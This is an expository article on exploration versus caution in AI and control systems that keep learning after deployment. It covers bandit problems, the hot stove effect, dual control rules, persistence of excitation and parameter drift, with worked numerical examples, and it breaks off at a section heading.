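# Exploration and caution in AI systems that keep learning after deployment

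## What it means for a deployed system to keep learning

Most AI systems stop learning once a developer has trained, tested and deployed them. Their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed until someone trains a new version. In a system that keeps learning after deployment, an accepted suggestion or a failed booking changes how the system behaves next time. Its data therefore come from its own actions, which makes it difficult to run, because a system that avoids every uncertain action also collects no evidence about those actions.

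### The loop and its three forms

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The rule may come from an engineer or from training. A system that learns after deployment keeps updating its policy based on the results of its actions. For example, a coding assistant proposes an edit, and the software records whether the programmer keeps it. Another program converts that record into a number called the reward, such as 1 for a kept edit and 0 for a deleted one. An update then shifts the policy towards the kind of edit that earned reward, and the assistant uses the updated policy for the next request. Training on rewards like these is called reinforcement learning.

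Language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can keep what they learn in their weights, in material stored outside them, or in both. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning for agents along these lines. In practice, deployed systems learn through continuous weight updates, periodic retraining on logs, or stored memory with fixed weights.

Continuous weight updates happen while the system is serving users. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) runs two processes side by side. One answers requests and stores each exchange in a buffer, with a score from an automatic checker. Once the buffer holds enough examples, the other trains a small add-on set of weights on random batches from it and loads the result into the running server. In the paper's test, an 8-billion-parameter model had to follow a set of complex rules while an attacker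 model kept adapting its messages to make it break them. Without learning, the model followed the rules 27.2% of the time. After 100 scenarios, the best of three training methods had raised that to 75.2%.

Data are on-policy when they come from the same version of the system that the update is adjusting, so the exchanges stored in the buffer become slightly less on-policy with each update. Fallah and colleagues found that, with one of the three methods, reusing an exchange for up to 25 updates helped, but keeping it for 50 made training unstable. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new weights several times a day partly to keep its data on-policy.

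Periodic retraining updates a deployed system in rounds. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models play simple text games without being given the rules, and collected the logs. On the server, the model wrote out lessons from the logs. The researchers then trained it to answer as it did with the lessons in its context, but without them there, and the new version went back to play. Each round used 1,280 or 6,400 recorded games, and success rates rose from round to round. The policy doesn't change between rounds, so an operator has time to test each version before release, but the deployed system acts on old lessons in the meantime.

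A deployed system can learn by storing memories, without changing its weights. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a simulated bank's customer-service agent a store of short written rules, which the agent added to after each conversation. With only a correct-or-incorrect verdict as feedback, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same model without memory, and to 2.6 times when it also received the right answer after each failure. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most deployed agents favour stores of this kind because an operator can read and delete an entry in a file far more easily than a fact stored in weights. Such an agent's behaviour can still change while its weights stay the same. *Memento-Skills* (2026) defines the policy in terms of both the model and the memory, so the policy changes whenever the memory does. An operator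 who reviews new models but not new memories therefore leaves part of the policy unreviewed.

The best form of learning seems to depend on the task. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran one model through 109 tasks in four environments, such as a code repository and a database. Replaying past attempts in the model's context (its input text) raised mean success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it only to 51.6%. In the contest with an adaptive attacker, however, context alone left the model slightly worse than no learning at all (24.1%). A plausible reason is that a repository has stable facts worth remembering, while an adaptive attacker has few. The weight updates were based on comparing 16 parallel attempts at each task, each in a fresh copy of the environment. A live system can rarely make such comparisons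 because it answers a customer only once.

### Feedback on the action taken

Most deployed systems see only the outcome of the action they chose. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, whereas a weather forecaster finds out whether it rained regardless of the forecast. Theorists study learning from such partial feedback under the name of bandit problems, after the slot machines once known as one-armed bandits. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that if an action is not played, "its quality cannot be directly assessed".

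Most decisions about such a system depend on four further concepts. The baseline policy is the one already in use, whose performance and risk the operator knows well enough to fall back on it. Exploration means taking an action partly to learn from its result. Caution means acting less strongly, or not at all, because the effect of an action is uncertain. Regret, the usual measure of how well a learner has balanced the two, is the total reward lost compared with always having taken the best action. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) compares the learner with an agent who knew the options' payoffs beforehand. An operator therefore has to estimate regret rather than read it directly from a log, and the estimate is least accurate for options the system has hardly tried.

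### Five trials of a better option

Suppose the baseline policy succeeds on 70% of requests, and that the operator knows this figure well from long use. A new option truly succeeds on 80%, which nobody knows. The system tries the new option on five requests and drops it for good if its observed success rate is below 70%. Three successes out of five make 60%, so the option needs at least four to survive. The chance of that is

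5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.737,

and so the system abandons the better option about 26% of the time.

After that, the system loses an average of 0.1 successes per request, or 1,000 over 10,000 requests. Its ordinary performance figures don't show the loss, because the baseline still succeeds at its usual 70%. The only visible sign is that the log has just five entries for the rejected option, all of them old. A longer trial reduces the risk of wrongly rejecting the option but doesn't eliminate it. Under the same rule, the system makes this mistake about 9% of the time with 20 trials and about 3% with 50.

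The opposite error is to accept a worse option. If the new option truly succeeds on only 60% of requests, it still passes the five trials about 34% of the time. The system can correct this error, even though its rate looks like the worse of the two, because every use of the accepted option is another measurement. If the operator applies the 70% rule again after 100 more uses, only about 3% of these wrongly accepted options will still pass, and the mistake will have lost about ten successes. A wrongly rejected option is no longer used, so it produces no data that could correct the error.

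The five-trial rule is crude, but calculating more carefully does not remove the asymmetry. A "greedy" learner tries each option once and then always takes the one with the higher average. If the better option fails on its single trial and the worse one succeeds, the learner stays with the worse one for ever, because the better option's average remains at zero and the worse one's can never fall to zero. With success rates of 80% and 70%, this happens 14% of the time. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) proves that such failures are typical in a wider setting, where each user makes several choices in a row, sees everyone's past results and explores only as far as doing so improves the results of those few choices. Averaged over possible cases, regret then grows in proportion to time, whereas with a good bandit algorithm it would grow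 far more slowly. However, even a greedy learner can come close to the best possible regret when the situations it meets are varied enough, because the variety provides some of the information it would otherwise have to explore to get.

A system can also come to underestimate an option without dropping it altogether. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) describes a learner that samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The option's true value is zero and its payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 59% of the time, because early bad luck is followed by fewer samples and so has more weight in the average. A learner that applies Bayes' rule correctly is unbiased on average. But Denrell shows that, with normally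 distributed payoffs and beliefs, most such learners still underestimate the option if they sample it more when they think well of it.

This is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which was burnt on a hot stove lid and then would not sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, found that the effect biases learners most against risky and novel options. Slower or less precise learning weakens this bias, but also makes learners persist longer with poor options. Control engineers call a severe form of the effect the turn-off phenomenon, in which a cautious controller acts so little that it stops learning and therefore stays cautious.

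The same error can occur in written memory. When Tablan and colleagues gave their agent only the verdict, they let it record only a warning about what to avoid after a failure. That is a sensible precaution on a benchmark whose verdicts are always right. In a real bank, however, a good approach sometimes fails because the customer gave a wrong account number. A warning based on that failure would steer the agent away from the approach in later conversations, where trying it again could show that the warning was wrong.

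### Losses that nobody can reverse, and who bears them

The discussion so far treats a failed trial as one failed request. That is about right when the loss is recoverable, as when a programmer can delete a bad edit or an operator can restore the previous version. It is not right for harm that can't be undone, such as a serious injury or a wiped disk with no backup. The asymmetry still holds for such harm, but it no longer favours trying things. If an unsafe action is wrongly classed as safe, taking it will produce data that correct the error, but only by causing the harm.

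Short trials are also much weaker evidence about rare harm than about success rates. Five trials without an accident are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with an accident rate as high as 45%. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 accident-free trials. So a rule that rejects a good option 26% of the time is too cautious for code suggestions but may be appropriate for a command that could erase a customer's records.

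It also matters who bears the loss, which regret doesn't measure because it adds everyone's rewards into one total. In the example, the five users who receive the new option lose half a success between them if it is really the 60% one, while thousands of later users gain if it is the 80% one. Banihashem and colleagues start from the observation that individuals are reluctant to explore for the sake of others. An operator who explores on users' behalf overrides that reluctance, usually without asking them, whereas an operator who loses revenue in a trial has at least chosen to run it.

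Researchers handle consent unevenly when they test AI systems on live users. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a live test in which reinforcement learning chose how a social network responded to abusive accounts. To limit harm to innocent users, the researchers included only accounts that their classifiers marked as abusive with high confidence. They did not ask for separate consent, partly because people who know they are in a security study may behave differently, and their reviewers accepted the terms of service as sufficient notice. These are good reasons to think that asking would have spoiled the study, but they do not show that the users agreed. Another team placed undisclosed AI accounts in live online discussions and had to stop after moderators, users and platform administrators objected. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the complaints included the lack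 of informed consent and the accounts' use of invented identities, some built around trauma.

### Why not freeze the system?

These hazards are a reason to leave the policy unchanged after testing, and most language-model agents do run with fixed weights. By 2026, though, several kinds of product learned during use, including coding assistants, agents with stored memory, and systems that match drivers to riders. Adaptation was also reaching factories. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reported a new feature for adjusting industrial vision software to changing production conditions.

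The fullest argument for going further comes from Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. They do not claim that every system should keep learning. A checkers program that has solved the game has nothing left to learn. Their claim concerns what they call measurable deployment, where the system lacks the capacity or resources to reach an optimal policy but still receives a reward signal that it can trust. There, they argue, no policy within reach is best in every situation to come, so the best learner is one that never settles. They give four reasons why a fixed policy falls behind:

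- The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes.
- The surroundings change by themselves, with the seasons or as hardware wears.
- The people in charge change the goal.
- Situations arise that no finite period of training contained.

The usual remedy is to wait until performance drops below some threshold and then retrain, so performance repeatedly declines and recovers. Behdin and colleagues propose letting the system decide when and how to update. Their clearest commercial example is Lyft, which began updating its driver-matching policy from live results in 2021, after extensive tests that alternated between policies in production. Lyft attributed more than $30 million a year in extra revenue to the new system, but that figure alone does not show how much of the gain came from continued learning and how much from a better matching method.

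The most important objection to learning after deployment is about safety, since a developer can test a fixed policy exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that conditions change after release, so a fixed policy either degrades unsafely or needs people to intervene, which has risks of its own. This is a strong argument against never updating, but a much weaker one against an operator who retrains every month and tests each version. Behdin and colleagues concede a good deal to that operator when they advise practitioners to monitor the system constantly and keep a fallback policy.

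A system can also learn continually without getting the information it needs. The greedy learner in the two-option example updates its estimate of the worse option after every request, making it more and more precise, but has only one observation of the better option, from its first day.

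## Dual control and how much to spend on learning

A greedy learner values an action only by its immediate reward, so it never gives up reward to gain information. A learner that tries everything gives up too much reward for information it will seldom use. In 1960 the Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum posed the problem of finding the right balance for a controller that has to steer a process without knowing all of its properties. Each action moves the process and also shows how the process responds. Dual control means choosing each action for both its immediate effect and the information it brings. Control engineers call exploration "probing", which means deliberately disturbing the process to measure it.

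### Why dynamic programming rarely gives the answer

Dynamic programming solves Feldbaum's problem in principle. It treats the controller's belief about the unknown quantities as part of the state of the process, and Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, calls this enlarged state the hyperstate. An engineer computes the best action and its expected loss for every hyperstate that could arise at the last step, then works back to the present, adding at each step the expected loss from later steps. This values information correctly, because an action that reduces uncertainty leads to hyperstates with lower expected losses.

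The number of hyperstates makes the problem hard to solve. With one measured quantity and one unknown parameter, a hyperstate consists of the measured value and the mean and variance of the belief about the parameter. Åström (2020), in *Adaptive Control*, reduces these three numbers to two by rescaling and solves the problem on a grid of 128 by 128 points. A second unknown parameter adds another mean, another variance and a covariance, which leaves five numbers after the same rescaling. A grid of the same resolution would need about 34 billion points.

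Some processes need no probing, because the controller learns equally fast whatever it does. In the 1970s, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse defined a control as having a dual effect if it changes the uncertainty of later estimates as well as the state. Without a dual effect, the optimal approach for linear processes with quadratic costs is certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the current best estimate were the truth. They also argued the converse, but *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) reports that later researchers found a counterexample. A dual effect can arise easily. In Corva's own example, a sensor's noise has a variance of 1 when the state is 0 and 5 when the state is 2, so a controller that stays at 0 gets about three times as much information from its next reading as one that moves to 2.

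### Three rules for one unknown gain

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain the problem with perhaps the simplest process that has it:

x' = ax + bu + noise.

Here x might be the gap between a room's temperature and its target, u the heater setting, and x' the gap one step later. The number a is known, but the gain b, the effect of one unit of action, is unknown. The controller's belief about b is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and the noise has variance q. The aim is to keep x near zero, so the penalty at each step is the square of x'.

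Certainty equivalence puts m in place of b and makes the predicted next state zero:

u = −ax/m.

The cautious rule minimises the expected squared next state, which is

(ax + mu)² + vu² + q.

The middle term is the price of not knowing b, and it grows with the square of the action. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −amx/(m² + v).

This is the certainty-equivalent action with v added to the denominator, so the two are the same when v is zero, and this one shrinks as uncertainty grows.

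What the controller learns also depends on u. After it observes x', Bayes' rule gives b a new variance of

v' = vq/(q + vu²).

An action of zero leaves the variance where it was, and a large one cuts it sharply. Neither rule takes this into account.

The two-step rule does. At the last step there is no later decision to inform, so the cautious rule is optimal there, and its expected cost from state x' is q + a²v'x'²/(m'² + v'), where m' is the updated mean. The two-step rule therefore picks the first action that minimises the expected value of

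x'² + q + a²v'x'²/(m'² + v').

No formula gives the minimum, because m' appears in the denominator and depends on a result the controller has not yet seen. A computer can find the minimum, though, by averaging over possible results for each candidate u. Looking three steps ahead puts one such calculation inside another, which is why the exact method ends up needing so much computation.

Suppose a = 1, x = 1 and q = 1, and the belief about b has mean 0.5 and variance 4. For the last column below, also suppose that the second action follows the cautious rule.

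| First action | u | Expected squared next state | New variance of b | Expected cost of both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.88 |
| Cautious | −0.12 | 1.94 | 3.79 | 4.79 |
| Two-step | −0.30 | 2.08 | 2.94 | 4.63 |
| Certainty-equivalent | −2.00 | 17.00 | 0.24 | 19.0 |

Certainty equivalence does badly because it treats the mean of 0.5 as the true value of b, even though the standard deviation is 2. If b is 2.5, an action of −2 sends the state from 1 to −4, and if b is −1.5 it sends it to 4. A smaller mean makes things worse. With m = 0.05, the rule gives u = −20 and an expected squared next state of 1,601. Klenske and Hennig note that large overshoots, at the start or after a parameter changes, are typical of this rule. The large actions do make b quick to estimate, but this is accidental and comes with very large errors in the state.

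The two-step rule's loss is 0.14 higher than the cautious rule's on the first step and 0.30 lower on the second. Its first-step loss is also higher than the loss from doing nothing. Accepting that loss is sensible only because a second step can use the information gained, and the same information would be worth more if more steps followed. An operator deciding how much to explore therefore needs an estimate of how often the system will use what it learns.

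The rule also needs a value of v that matches the actual uncertainty. If the operator sets v too low, the calculation underestimates the value of learning and the rule probes too little. The operator can detect this mistake from the prediction errors. With u = −0.30, the squared error should average q + vu², or 1.36, so an average near 3 over a long run of similar steps would mean that v is too low or the noise is larger than assumed.

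### The turn-off phenomenon

The cautious action in the example removes only about 5% of the variance of b. At the next step the controller is almost as uncertain as before, so it again acts weakly and learns little, which is a mild form of the turn-off phenomenon. If the state stayed at 1 and the mean at 0.5, the variance would take 11 steps to halve.

Two changes to the example make the problem severe. The first is to set the mean of the belief about b to zero. The cautious action is then exactly zero, so the controller never acts and never learns. Noise makes the state wander, and its expected square grows from 1 to 101 over 100 steps. The controller could have corrected this if it had once found out the sign of b. The second change is to let b itself drift. If the drift adds 0.21 to the variance at each step, it cancels everything the controller learns from the cautious action. Ritschel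 (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, recommends the cautious rule only for processes whose parameters are constant or nearly so, and adds that turn-off usually occurs when the gain or the control signal is small.

During turn-off, the controller's actions are small and the variance of its estimate stays flat, while the error it should be correcting persists or grows. A controller that has learned its task and reached its target also takes small actions, so an operator should plot the variance of the estimate beside the size of the actions. In the example, one step removes 5% of the variance under the cautious rule, 26% under the two-step rule and 94% under certainty equivalence.

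### Caution and probing as separate costs

*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) divides the expected cost of an action into three parts. The deterministic part is the cost if the estimates were exact and there were no noise. The caution term is the cost of present uncertainty and future noise, which the action cannot remove but can make more or less harmful. The probing term is the cost of the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions, and an informative action lowers this term. The controller searches for the action that minimizes the sum of the three parts.

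They tested the method on a two-step process like the one above, with a constant push away from the target and a small penalty for acting. In the first case, the belief about b had mean −0.5 and variance 0.5. The deterministic part alone was lowest at an action of 2.53. The caution term rose steeply with the size of the action and the probing term fell gently, so the sum was lowest at 1.33. The true optimum, which they found by simulation, was 1.63. In this case uncertainty was on balance a reason to act less. The probing rule did slightly worse than the plain cautious rule, with a loss of 17.35 against 17.24.

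Probing helped a lot only in the case with a prior mean of zero. There, certainty equivalence, the cautious rule and two published learning algorithms all chose a first action of zero, with an average cost of 24.10. The probing rule chose 2.40, with a cost of 18.70, while the best possible action was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60. In the other cases, the other rules learned enough by accident, and in one with noisier dynamics the probing rule had a cost of 15.07, compared with 14.55 for the cautious rule. Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that none of the approximate methods was superior overall. Their horizon was only two steps, which leaves little time to use what is learned, but the results still suggest checking whether the system already learns enough from ordinary operation before adding probing.

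Karl Johan Åström and Anders Helmersson computed the exact rule over longer horizons in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986). Their process is the one above with a = 1, which engineers call an integrator because it adds up its inputs. After rescaling, the best action depends on the ratio of the state to the standard deviation of the noise and the ratio of the mean of b to its own standard deviation. According to Åström's 1987 account, all three rules agree when the estimate of b is precise, and the exact rule stays close to the cautious one when the state is far from its target, since a large error requires an action big enough to be informative anyway. The exact rule acts more strongly than the cautious one when the estimate is poor and the error is moderate. The worked example is in that region, with ratios of 1 and 0.25.

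Under the exact rule, a small shift in belief can also make the best action jump from a small cautious one to a large probing one. In Åström's simulation, the gain varied tenfold in size and changed sign halfway through. The controller handled this with little difficulty, jumping between caution and probing as the gain passed through zero. Someone watching only the actions might mistake such a jump for a fault.

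### Cheaper rules that still probe

The exact rule is too hard to compute for most processes, so engineers approximate it. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, notes that many approximations start from the cautious rule and add active probing.

With **added noise**, the controller computes its usual action and adds a random disturbance. In the worked example, adding +0.5 or −0.5 to the cautious action at random raises the expected squared next state from 1.94 to 3.00. The variance of b falls to 1.6 if the disturbance reinforces the cautious action, but only to 2.5 if it opposes it. Both disturbances raise the expected squared next state equally, so the controller learns more for the same loss by pushing further in the direction it would already move. Random noise does not favor that direction. It also keeps causing the same loss after the estimate has become precise, unless the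 operator reduces it. There is too much noise if the variance has levelled off near zero while the disturbances continue.

Ritschel describes a rule that sets a minimum size for the action. If the cautious action is smaller, the rule replaces it with one of the minimum size in the same direction. This does not prevent turn-off, but it perturbs the process when turn-off happens. The operator can instead set an upper limit on the next variance. To bring the variance down to 2 in the example, the action must be at least 0.5 in size, and the cost at u = −0.5 is 2.56. Under both rules someone has to choose the limit, and a limit that suits one state of knowledge may be wasteful in another.

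**An information bonus.** The controller subtracts from the expected cost a reward for reducing the variance of b. One convenient version rewards the ratio of the old variance to the new. With q = 1 and a weight w on the reward, the best action is

u = −amx/(m² + (1 − w)v).

A weight of 0 gives the cautious rule, a weight of 1 gives certainty equivalence, and larger weights favor still larger actions. In the example, w = 0.65 reproduces the two-step action of −0.30. The rule takes little compute but is sensitive to the weight. At w = 1.0625 the denominator is zero, and from there on the reward for information outgrows the penalty on the action, however large the action is. If a small change in the weight or the estimate changes the action sharply, the weight is too close to this point. A hard limit on the action is a sensible safeguard.

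**A limited look-ahead.** The controller solves a two-step problem, takes the first action, updates its belief and solves a new two-step problem. Wang, Colin and colleagues, in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, apply this to a problem where the best action is −θ for an unknown θ, and where larger actions give more precise measurements. With mean m and variance v for θ, the first action minimises

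u² + 2mu + v/(1 + vu²).

The first two terms pull the action towards −m, the certainty-equivalent action, and the last one falls as the action grows in magnitude. With a variance of 2, the minimum is at about −0.76 instead of −0.1 if the mean is 0.1. If the mean is 5, it is at −5.01, because an action of −5 is already informative. The belief and the horizon determine the amount of probing, so nobody has to set a weight for it. Over ten steps, Wang and colleagues compared the method with certainty equivalence and four standard ways of exploring, including decaying noise. The results were encouraging, but they stress that none of the approximations is sure to beat the others over long horizons. A two-step look-ahead can also miss a probe that worsens control at first and takes many steps to make up for it.

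Further approximation makes longer look-aheads possible. Klenske and Hennig revive a method that Tse and Bar-Shalom published in 1973. The method first plans a path as if the estimates were exact, then approximates the cost of deviations from that path, including the effect of future measurements, and finally searches for the current action with the lowest total cost. The search is slow because it repeats the first two stages for every candidate action, but in the 1970s a run of 20 steps with six unknown parameters took only about 45 seconds on a mainframe. *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Cervin, 1998) instead trains a function to approximate the long-run cost for the integrator with a varying gain. The resulting controller performed much better than both certainty equivalence and the cautious rule.

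### When plain noise is enough

A simple method is close to the best possible for linear-quadratic control, an important class of problems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in the state and action. Regret here is the extra cost compared with a controller that knew the parameters from the start. Max Simchowitz and Dylan Foster proved in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) that certainty equivalence with added random noise has regret that grows as the square root of time. They also proved that no method can improve on that rate when all the parameters are unknown.

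A short calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the variance of the added noise at step t is 1/√t. The noise adds loss in proportion to its variance, and over T steps the variances sum to about 2√T. The controller also learns more as this sum grows, so the squared error of its estimates shrinks roughly as 1/√t. A slightly wrong controller adds loss proportional to that squared error, because the loss is flat near its minimum, and these additions also sum to a multiple of √T. Estimation errors account for most of the added loss if the noise fades faster than this, and the noise itself does if it fades more slowly. Some noise has to continue for as long as the controller runs, because a fixed linear rule alone does not provide persistence of excitation, the condition that inputs keep varying enough to determine the unknown quantities.

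This schedule adds noise with a total variance of about 200 over 10,000 steps and about 2,000 over a million. A constant variance of 0.02 adds the same total over the first 10,000 steps but reaches 20,000 after a million. If an operator leaves a fixed exploration rate in place for years, the loss from exploration therefore grows in proportion to time, while the information gained is worth less and less.

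The result assumes that the parameters don't change, that the process is close to linear, and that the controller starts with a rule that keeps the process stable. For a deployed system, that rule is a baseline policy that works. If the parameters do change, old data mislead the controller, and the fading noise leaves it unable to detect the change. The guarantee covers only long-run growth, so it permits a bad first hundred steps, which is where the worked example has its cost of 17. The look-ahead rules are better for short tasks or when mistakes would be serious. Some systems also add a check that allows a probe only if a trusted policy can recover from it.

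Random noise can also be a slow way to learn about a process that has directions that are hard to excite. In *Sequential learning and control*, Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2023) design the disturbance instead. They combine sine waves of chosen frequencies and set the amplitudes to use as little energy as possible while reducing uncertainty enough to design a controller with guaranteed performance. The controller runs after the exploration phase. In their example of a hard-to-learn system, this method did better than random exploration. The guarantee holds with a stated probability and relies on normally distributed noise of known variance, a directly measured state and a long exploration phase.

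Industrial experience also supports the simpler methods. The self-tuning regulator, an adaptive controller from the 1970s, estimates a model of the process and designs its control as if the estimates were correct. Åström's lecture slides report that such a regulator raised an ore crusher's production by 15%, and that another cut a ship's fuel consumption by 3%. Ore and sea both vary constantly, which may partly explain why these controllers could learn without deliberate probing.

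### Randomising only while data are insufficient

The rules so far assume random noise with a known distribution. Anders Rantzer, a control theorist at Lund University, instead lets an imaginary opponent choose both the disturbances and the unknown gain to do the most damage. He looks for a minimax rule, which keeps the worst-case loss as small as possible. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) gives the exact optimum for a first version of the problem, in which acting carries no penalty, the direction of the input's effect is unknown, and the state's dynamics are known only to belong to a restricted family. In simulations with 10 and 100 state variables, the controller reached its target after almost exactly 10 and 100 steps, when it had enough data to estimate every direction. Its estimates then improved more slowly, because a process that stays on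 target produces less information.

Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, extends the approach to a gain of unknown size as well as unknown sign, and to actions that have a cost. The rule has four steps:

1. For each gain that the assumptions allow, compute how large the past disturbances must have been if that gain were the true one.
2. Select the gain that gives the highest worst-case cost, after subtracting a penalty for the disturbances it requires. Compare the evidence for it with the evidence for the same gain with the opposite sign.
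3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, which grows with the square of the state, use the certainty-equivalent action for the selected gain.
4. Otherwise, take a random action of the same average size, with a mean that moves from zero towards the certainty-equivalent action as evidence accumulates.

The action is random because any predictable push would be in the wrong direction for one of the two signs, and the opponent would choose that sign. The rule sets the action's mean so that the expected cost is the same for both signs.

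Suppose a = 1 and the gain is either 1 or −1, with weights of 0.9 on the squared state and 0.1 on the squared action. When the state is 1 and there is no evidence about the sign, the rule can choose between pushes of 0.92 and −0.92 with equal probability, whereas the cautious rule with a mean of zero would not push at all. With half the evidence it needs, the rule would choose the push that suits the likelier sign 75% of the time. If there is no disturbance, a single push is enough to identify the sign, because the wrong sign could explain the result only with a disturbance of 1.84. After that, the action is no longer random.

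The theorem bounds the expected total cost by a multiple of the total squared disturbance, for any disturbances. In this example, its conditions allow a multiple of about 7.3. If the size of the gain can be anywhere from 1 to 2, the multiple rises to about 16.3, so a wider range of possible gains weakens the guarantee.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The process must be linear and unchanging, with a single input and a state that the controller measures exactly. The matrix that describes how the state evolves without input must be known. The gain must lie within known bounds and allow good control once the controller has identified it. Its size must be at least 1 in the theorem's units, which excludes the gains near zero where turn-off is most likely. If the true gain leaves the permitted range, even the best-fitting gain within that range will require larger and larger disturbances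 to explain the data, and an operator can monitor their size. The bound applies to a total over time, averaged over the controller's own random choices. It doesn't prevent one large excursion, so it can't replace a safety limit where a single bad state would do permanent harm.

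## Persistence of excitation and whether the data can teach anything

A system can collect data for years without learning what it needs if its inputs don't vary in the right ways. Suppose a shop's system always sends customers a discount and a reminder together. It can estimate from its log how much the pair raises sales, but not how much either message does alone. The log lacks persistence of excitation because the two inputs never vary separately.

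### The condition and how to check it

Let d be the effect of the discount and r the effect of the reminder. For each customer the system records an input vector w with two entries, each 1 if it sent that message and 0 if it didn't, and the resulting sales are

y = d·w₁ + r·w₂ + noise.

The outer product wwᵀ is a 2 × 2 matrix that holds the products of the entries of w with each other. The inputs are persistently exciting if there is a window length T and a positive number α such that, over every window of T steps,

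sum of wwᵀ ≥ αI.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inequality means that the smallest eigenvalue of the sum is at least α. When the noise variance is 1, the sum is the information matrix. Its smallest eigenvalue measures how much information the window contains about the combination of d and r that the data determine least precisely. The estimate of that combination has a variance equal to the noise variance divided by this eigenvalue.

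| Messages over ten steps | Sum of outer products | Eigenvalues | Variance of the worst estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both every time | (10, 10; 10, 10) | 20 and 0 | Unlimited |
| Both nine times, reminder alone once | (9, 9; 9, 10) | 18.5 and 0.49 | 2.1 |
| Each alone five times | (5, 0; 0, 5) | 5 and 5 | 0.2 |

The constant input fails because every pair of effects with the same total fits the data equally well. If the total is 3, d could be 2 and r could be 1, or d could be 0 and r could be 3. To estimate the hardest combination of d and r with a standard error of 0.05, the system needs a smallest eigenvalue of 400. The third pattern reaches this in 800 steps and the second in about 8,200, but the first never does.

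Feedback can produce the same failure even when the state and the input both vary. Take the process x' = ax + bu + noise from the previous section, but with a unknown as well as b. If the controller always uses u = −kx, the vector (x, u) is always (x, −kx), which stays on one line however much x moves. The data then determine only a − bk, so a fixed linear rule needs added noise to separate a from b.

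The condition must also hold in every window, so an operator who ran a thorough trial in the first month has excitation only in that month. The fading noise of the previous section fails the strict condition too, because its total variance over 100 steps falls from about 1 starting at step 10,000 to 0.1 starting at step 1,000,000.

To check a running system, an operator scales the inputs to comparable units and picks a window shorter than the time over which the process changes. The operator then computes the smallest eigenvalue at regular intervals and compares it with the noise variance. The corresponding eigenvector identifies the poorly measured combination, which in the shop's case is the difference between the two effects.

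*Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2018) proves that, under persistence of excitation, an estimator converges if it moves continuously in proportion to its prediction error. Its squared error shrinks by at least a fixed fraction in each window. If two inputs of size 1 take turns, each for one unit of time, the paper's formula guarantees a reduction of at least 11% per cycle. Solving the equations directly gives 86%, so the bound greatly underestimates how fast the estimator converges.

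In a feedback loop, engineers choose the reference signal, meaning the target that the output should follow, but not the signals inside the loop. Boyd and Sastry (1986), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control*, showed that the reference needs at least as many frequencies as there are unknown parameters, where a constant counts as one and a sine wave as two. A constant plus one sine wave is enough for three unknowns. With too few frequencies, the estimates approach the set of values that fit the data but may never settle on one of them. For two unknowns and a constant reference, that set is a line. The result assumes no disturbances and a linear process with the structure the designer expected. Jenkins and colleagues show that even under these assumptions, a sufficiently varied reference does not guarantee quick learning, because how much the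 internal signals vary depends on where the system starts. Convergence can be arbitrarily slow from a distant start.

### Why good performance does not prove it

In Boyd and Sastry's setting, the output error goes to zero whether or not the estimates are right. Likewise, a model with d = 0 and r = 3 forecasts the shop's sales perfectly until the shop sends a reminder alone. Good control can even make the data less informative. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, simulated a satellite whose controller trains a small neural network as it runs. They point out that a higher control gain removes the tracking error faster, which leaves the network a less varied signal to learn from. They also warn of parameter drift, in which the weights keep changing indefinitely while the tracking error stays small.

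Even a tiny disturbance can cause drift. Tsakalis (1997) proves this for a wide class of estimators in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*. To illustrate the construction, suppose the true effect of an input is 1 and the system has been using inputs of 0.01. A disturbance of 0.02 then produces outputs of 0.03, as if the effect were 3, and the estimate converges to 3. When the system later needs an input of 1, its prediction is wrong by about 2. Making the disturbance smaller does not reduce this worst-case error, because the same error occurs if the input is proportionally smaller. Protection from drift therefore depends in practice on the size of the excitation relative to the disturbances, and an eigenvalue slightly above zero provides little.

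### A worked burst

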